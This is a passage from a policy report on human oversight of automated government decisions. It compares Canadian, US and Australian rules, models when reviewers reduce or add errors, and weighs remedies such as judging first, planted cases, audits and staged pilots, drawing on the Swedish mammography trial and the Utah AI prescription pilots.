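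These were the requirements in 2024. The Secretariat planned to publish amendments in late spring 2025, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision at impact levels III and IV, the two highest. Defenders of formulas would object, with some justification, that the Directive doesn't require departments to check whether officials make fewer errors than the system, or require anyone to publish how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other. If the system made fewer errors of both kinds, the rule could make the most serious decisions less accurate.

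### The US rules for "high-impact" AI

The US rules come closer to requiring a comparison with officials. Vought (2025) set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which he issued as director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo, known as M-25-21, binds federal agencies but not county courts. AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions about bail, sentencing or benefits.

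Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. They must also assess its expected benefits "as compared to existing agency processes". But they may support that comparison with "qualitative analysis", so an agency could comply without counting its staff's errors. Someone must sign to accept the risk. OMB wants this done at the "lowest appropriate level", whereas Canada gives responsibility to a senior official.

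M-25-21 also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a system like Robodebt and probably would not cover the aged care tool.

Human involvement can also exempt a system from the safeguards. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards.

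OPM's argument holds if officials review each case independently. But research on automation bias gives good reason to doubt that they always will, and an agency that accepts OPM's reading no longer has to run the tests that could show whether they do.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards for a particular system if following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Wilkinson reports that Homeland Security went further in a policy that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer may waive any requirement of the department's own policy, including its ban on using AI for improper mass surveillance or predictions of people's behaviour. Waivers must still comply with law and government-wide policy,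 but critics point out that they need no independent review and never expire.

OMB's list of memoranda showed no replacement for M-25-21 as of July 2026. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum, sets rules for buying language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### Australia's bill and framework

Australia has mandatory rules for government use of AI, but Chaney points out that they don't cover most automated decisions, because most systems, including Robodebt and the aged care tool, don't use AI. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions is voluntary. iTnews reports that the information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so.

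In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions. Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. The bill would carry out both of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automation, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also require agencies to assess risks and explain decisions, and would ban unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgments. OPAX last recorded the bill at its second reading, also on 7 September.

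Chaney's policy paper covers more of the eight conditions than the bill's summary does. She would require agencies to publish how each system works, including its weights and pre-launch test results. An independent body such as the Ombudsman would have the power to enforce the rules. For high-risk uses, external reviewers could make a new decision instead of running the tool again.

She would also require a person to check every high-risk decision and allow that person to change it. Nearly 85% of the 761 people in her electorate who answered her survey wanted human oversight of all automated decisions. But the paper doesn't propose testing whether those checks make the decisions more accurate, and the overrides by bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city suggest that they may not.

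## How to review without rubber-stamping or reflexive override

Whether a human check makes decisions more accurate depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of the machine's right answers that reviewers replace with wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

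Consider two benefits offices that each review 1,000 yes-or-no decisions from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Office A (*c* = 50%, *w* = 4%) | Office B (*c* = 5%, *w* = 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 of 900 | 81 of 900 |
| Total overrides | 86 | 86 |
| Errors after review | 86 | 176 |

Without review, there would be 100 errors. Review at Office A lowers that number by 14, while review at Office B raises it by 76. Office B's claimants would be better off if its staff approved everything unread. The override rate is 8.6% at both, so a manager who saw only that figure could not tell the offices apart. An override target would not help either, because staff could meet it by overruling anything.

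Review is hard to do well because right answers outnumber errors by nine to one. To reduce the total number of errors, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the machine improved so that it erred in only 2% of cases, they would have to be more than 49 times as likely. Office A's staff, overruling right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, would then correct 10 errors and spoil 39 right answers, leaving 49 errors where the machine alone would have made 20. An agency therefore has to measure its reviewers' performance again whenever the machine changes.

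The inequality treats all mistakes as equally bad. If instead wrongly refusing a family is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, a review of refusals is worthwhile as long as staff reverse fewer than three correct refusals for each wrong one.

### Judging before seeing the advice

To discourage officials from following a machine when it is wrong, an agency can make them record their own decision before its answer appears.

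In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested answers, which the researchers had made wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

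When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. People using the three designs that made them think first were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so on these questions even the better designs were worse than no advice.

Over all the questions, however, making people think first hardly changed their accuracy (57%, compared with 56%). So they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points on these averages, though a difference that small could be due to chance. If the gain when the AI was wrong and the loss when it was right both carried over to a machine that errs in 10% of cases, reviewers would correct 19 more errors in every 1,000 cases but change about 45 more right answers to wrong ones. On this rough calculation, making people think first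 works better with an unreliable machine than with a reliable one.

The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a short delay. An agency also shouldn't choose among them by asking staff which they like, because participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it.

The main drawback is time, because the machine saves no work if an official first decides every case herself. An agency might therefore ask for a first judgment in only one case in ten, chosen at random. Those cases would also show how much she relies on the machine. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the same sequence (first judgment, advice, final judgment) to measure how far people rely on AI. If an official changes her answer every time the machine disagrees with her, the agency has good reason to suspect rubber-stamping.

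*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This process did better than two radiologists alone. But the AI also added a third opinion, so the improvement can't all be credited to the radiologists' independent judgment.

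### Planted cases

Reviewers of an accurate machine see few errors, and people often miss things they rarely see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research on this "prevalence effect". People searching images make more mistakes when their target appears in about a tenth of the images or fewer. Researchers have found the effect in trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening.

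An agency can add files with known errors to the queue without telling reviewers which they are. This makes errors less rare and lets the agency measure *c*. To measure *w*, the agency should also add files it knows the machine got right. If a team catches 25 of 50 planted errors, its true value of *c* is probably between 36% and 64%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish Office A from Office B, but an agency would need far more planted files to judge each reviewer separately.

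Each file planted with an error to test reviewers takes as long to review as a real one, and the agency must ensure that nobody's payment depends on it. The results apply only to the kind of error planted. Changing one digit of a claimant's earnings tests whether staff compare the figure with her payslip, but not whether they would notice that a model gives too much weight to her postcode. Using the machine's own past mistakes, found through appeals and audits, would make the test more realistic.

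The technical fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool was an accidental test of this kind, on which the screeners did fairly well.

### Audits and time per case

In a random audit, a second official decides a sample of finished cases again without seeing the machine's answer or the reviewer's. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, because a reviewer who rubber-stamps everything leaves no overrides to inspect.

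Reflexive overriding is easier to find than rubber-stamping. If auditors checked 20 overrides from each of the two offices, they would expect to uphold about 12 of Office A's and one of Office B's. When staff agreed with the machine, about 5% of Office A's answers and 10% of Office B's were wrong, so auditors would need to check several hundred of these cases from each office to be confident of the difference. Auditors make mistakes too, so a second auditor should check any case in which the first disagrees with the reviewer.

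Audits cost money and can embarrass the agency that pays for them. As an incentive, Caputo proposes that American courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. A court could reasonably ask for audits of the human reviewers as well.

Time per case is much easier to record, but it can only show when a proper review did not happen. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers or the kinds of question where the AI was weak.

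Reviewers can also become more accurate without taking noticeably longer. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, cites a test in which radiologists spent 149 seconds per case with AI and 146 without it. With AI, they found 86% of cancers instead of 83% and correctly cleared 79% of healthy women instead of 77%.

An average review time can also hide careless refusals. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully considers the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because a computer gave them low scores. A benefits agency should therefore record review time separately for approvals and refusals.

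### Reasons for agreeing

Many institutions require officials to explain only departures from the standard answer, which makes agreement easier. Virginia required even less of its sentencing judges. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that they had to give written reasons only for sentences outside the state's guidelines. The guidelines allowed both prison and the alternative that the risk tool recommended, so judges could follow or ignore the tool without explaining why. Racial differences in how judges used the tool's scores became visible only when economists studied thousands of cases.

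Jérémie Lumbroso, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that every important decision should state what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. He defines a rubber stamp as an approval the reviewer would have given whatever the content. A reviewer who writes only "I agree with the refusal" could be rubber-stamping. "I agree because her March payslip shows $1,000, and I would have approved the claim if the payslip were for February" gives an auditor something to look up.

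People can also make up reasons afterwards to defend a decision. Lumbroso admits this, and says the Virginia research does not show that written reasons would have reduced the racial gap. His examples come mostly from his work with AI on software. The flight-simulator volunteers who knew they would have to justify their accuracy checked their instruments more often, which suggests that officials should know before they decide that they will have to give reasons.

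Judges already do something similar in other cases. In New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury must set out the facts and the legal conclusions. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court reversed a judgment because the judge had not shown how he arrived at the sum he awarded.

If writing a reason takes three minutes, writing one for each of 1,000 cases takes 50 hours. An agency could instead ask reviewers to give reasons for every override and for a random tenth of the cases where they agree with the machine, which would take about nine hours in Office A.

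Having the machine write the reasons would save time but defeat the purpose. Lumbroso cites research by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Later work found that people were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had a source to check. A link to the payslip will therefore probably help a reviewer more than a machine-written paragraph about it.

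### Feedback to each reviewer

An official who never learns how her overrides turned out can't tell whether they help. A benefits agency can show her by investigating some of the claims on which she and the machine disagreed, but a court can observe outcomes only for the people it releases.

With feedback, an agency can identify bad overriders much faster than good ones. If a reviewer were right in 5 of her 86 overrides, the agency could be confident that she was making things worse. If she were right in 50 of them, her true success rate could still be from about 48% to 68%, so the agency couldn't quite rule out that her overrides did no good.

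A regular count of all a reviewer's overrides, right and wrong, would give her less reason to overreact to a single case. Some of the bail judges described earlier became harsher after one released defendant committed a serious crime, with no detectable benefit. The count should distinguish small mistakes from large ones. In a Utah trial of AI prescription renewals, Doctronic grades each disagreement between its AI and a doctor by the risk to the patient, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

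There is little evidence that feedback alone makes people accurate. Goldberg's judges still did worse than a simple sum after 861 corrected answers. Feedback may be more reliable for helping managers decide who should review which cases.

### Sending only some cases to people

Computer scientists have developed methods that let a model decide the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a person. They call this "learning to defer", meaning that the machine defers to the human. In the simplest version, the model hands over any case where its confidence is below a threshold. In other versions, the model also estimates how likely the person is to be wrong, and keeps a difficult case if the person would probably do no better.

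Suppose the machine that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases refers its 100 lowest-confidence cases to officials, and these include 50 of its errors. If officials decide 80 of the 100 correctly, 70 errors remain (their 20 and the machine's other 50). That is fewer than Office A had after reviewing every case, and officials have ten times as long for each file. But no one reviews the 50 errors the machine made with higher confidence, so the agency still needs to audit a random sample of the cases the machine did not refer.

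Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods for choosing which cases a model passes to people, and found a problem: people received a disproportionate share of the rare cases. In one test, on chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the model passed on about a tenth of all the X-rays, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of those showing the condition. In tests on other data, making one kind of case rarer in training also increased its share of the cases people received.

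They then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When nine in ten were smooth, they classified 62% of them correctly. People also did worse on the galaxies that were not smooth when those were the common kind. The prevalence effect would predict the opposite. After a long run of the same answer, people may have felt that a different one was due. The researchers found some evidence for this explanation but did not design the experiment to test it.

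If benefit reviewers behave the same way, a model that sends them mostly valid but unusual claims could lead them to refuse some of those claims because they have approved so many in a row. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix of cases may be uneven. An agency could also add planted cases to balance the mix. There is little evidence yet for either idea. The participants had also just learned what a smooth galaxy looks like, so they may be more easily swayed than experienced caseworkers.

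### Appeals that reopen the result

Some errors will reach the people affected, however good the first review. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes one man's attempt to get Australia's Department of Home Affairs to correct such an error.

Mr D, as the report calls him, had applied for a protection visa and held a temporary "bridging" visa while he waited. The department refused his application, but one division of a tribunal overturned the refusal and told the department to reconsider. Three months later, another division said that it had no jurisdiction over his case because the first had already dealt with it. Staff recorded only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. As a result, in October 2023 the department's system processed his case as if he had never made a valid appeal, and automatically cancelled his bridging visa.

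His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told Mr D to apply for a new bridging visa, then refused him twice. In the first refusal, it wrongly stated that he had no valid application pending. In the second, it relied on the cancellation, which nobody had revoked. His employer had suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision it had already made, and told him to stop making new complaints. His third application succeeded.

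The ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department accepted all six of his recommendations, including an apology and a review of its safeguards for automated decisions.

People were involved throughout, and the department had everything it needed to find the mistake. A useful appeal would have required someone to read the tribunal's decision instead of the database entry, and given that person the power to restore the visa. Australia's aged care reviewers have no comparable power, because they can only enter new answers into the same tool.

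Huq's concern that appeals create new errors is a reason to be selective about which cases to reopen fully. Anderson asks agencies to check an automated result when there is a serious question about it. A document that contradicts the agency's record, such as the one Mr D's lawyer sent, should be enough to prompt a check. Checking it would have taken minutes, and an official with the document in front of her is unlikely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

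### Sweden's breast screening trial

The best evidence that a machine can direct human attention well comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

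Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pairs of radiologists. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, which cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one, since these include many that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, and it did.

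In terms of the inequality, the new system caught more errors without turning more right answers into wrong ones. A radiologist still read every scan, and the system used the machine mainly to decide which scans should get a second reader. A benefits agency could copy this by having one official decide ordinary claims and two decide those a model flags as doubtful. The trial can't separate the effect of choosing which scans got two readers from that of the help with detection, so an agency that copied only one part might not get the same result.

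Errors are also easier to discover in medicine than in courts and welfare offices. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent later, and a biopsy can show whether a suspicious scan was a false alarm.

### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is trying to decide how much human review an AI needs by reducing that review in steps. The state's AI office can suspend some state rules for a company for 12 months while monitoring the results. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

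For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

This order is sensible because the state learns about the AI while doctors can still stop its mistakes. But even if none of the 100 patients received a seriously wrong prescription, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3%, which may be tolerable for acne cream but not for heart medicine.

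In another Utah pilot, an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor must agree with more than 98% of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 for the pilot to move on. The agreement rate is the override rate in another form, so it has the same weakness. A doctor who approved everything without reading it would give the AI a perfect score. The standard would be much more informative if doctors decided a random sample of requests before seeing the AI's answer.

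The reviewers' independence matters for the same reason. One of the doctors overseeing the Nolla pilot is also the company's chief medical adviser. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides a partial safeguard by requiring monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI's refusals as well as its approvals, along with a random sample of cases.

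In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. News From The States reported that state officials refused because a doctor still had to approve every renewal. That was a good reason to let the first stage continue, but it can't justify moving to the next. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious harm, but it had no robust evidence of benefit.

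### What officials have tried

Most of these remedies have more support from laboratory experiments than from public offices.

| Remedy | Evidence from professionals at work | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Radiologists did well with the AI's result hidden | Volunteers followed fewer wrong suggestions |
| Planted cases | Only the accidental test in Allegheny County | Researchers use planted errors to measure reliance |
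| Random audits | In use in Utah, with no comparison group | None known |
| Time per case | None known as a remedy | Overseers found rushed checking ineffective |
| Reasons for agreeing | None known | Volunteers who had to justify their accuracy made fewer mistakes |
| Feedback on overrides | None known for officials using a machine | Mixed results in prediction experiments |
| Sending some cases to people | Sweden's randomized trial, for a second reader | Lopsided sets of cases made volunteers less accurate |
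| Appeals that reopen the result | Individual cases, such as Mr D's | None known |

The professionals in the strongest studies are radiologists, who read similar images all day and can eventually learn who had cancer. We don't know whether the same designs would help a caseworker or a judge, but an agency with many reviewers could test this. For example, it could randomly assign half of them to judge first and give both halves the same planted files. To detect an increase in *c* from 50% to 60%, each half would need to review about 400 planted errors. Each half would also need to review at least as many files that the machine got right, or the agency might mistake a new habit of overruling everything for better judgment.
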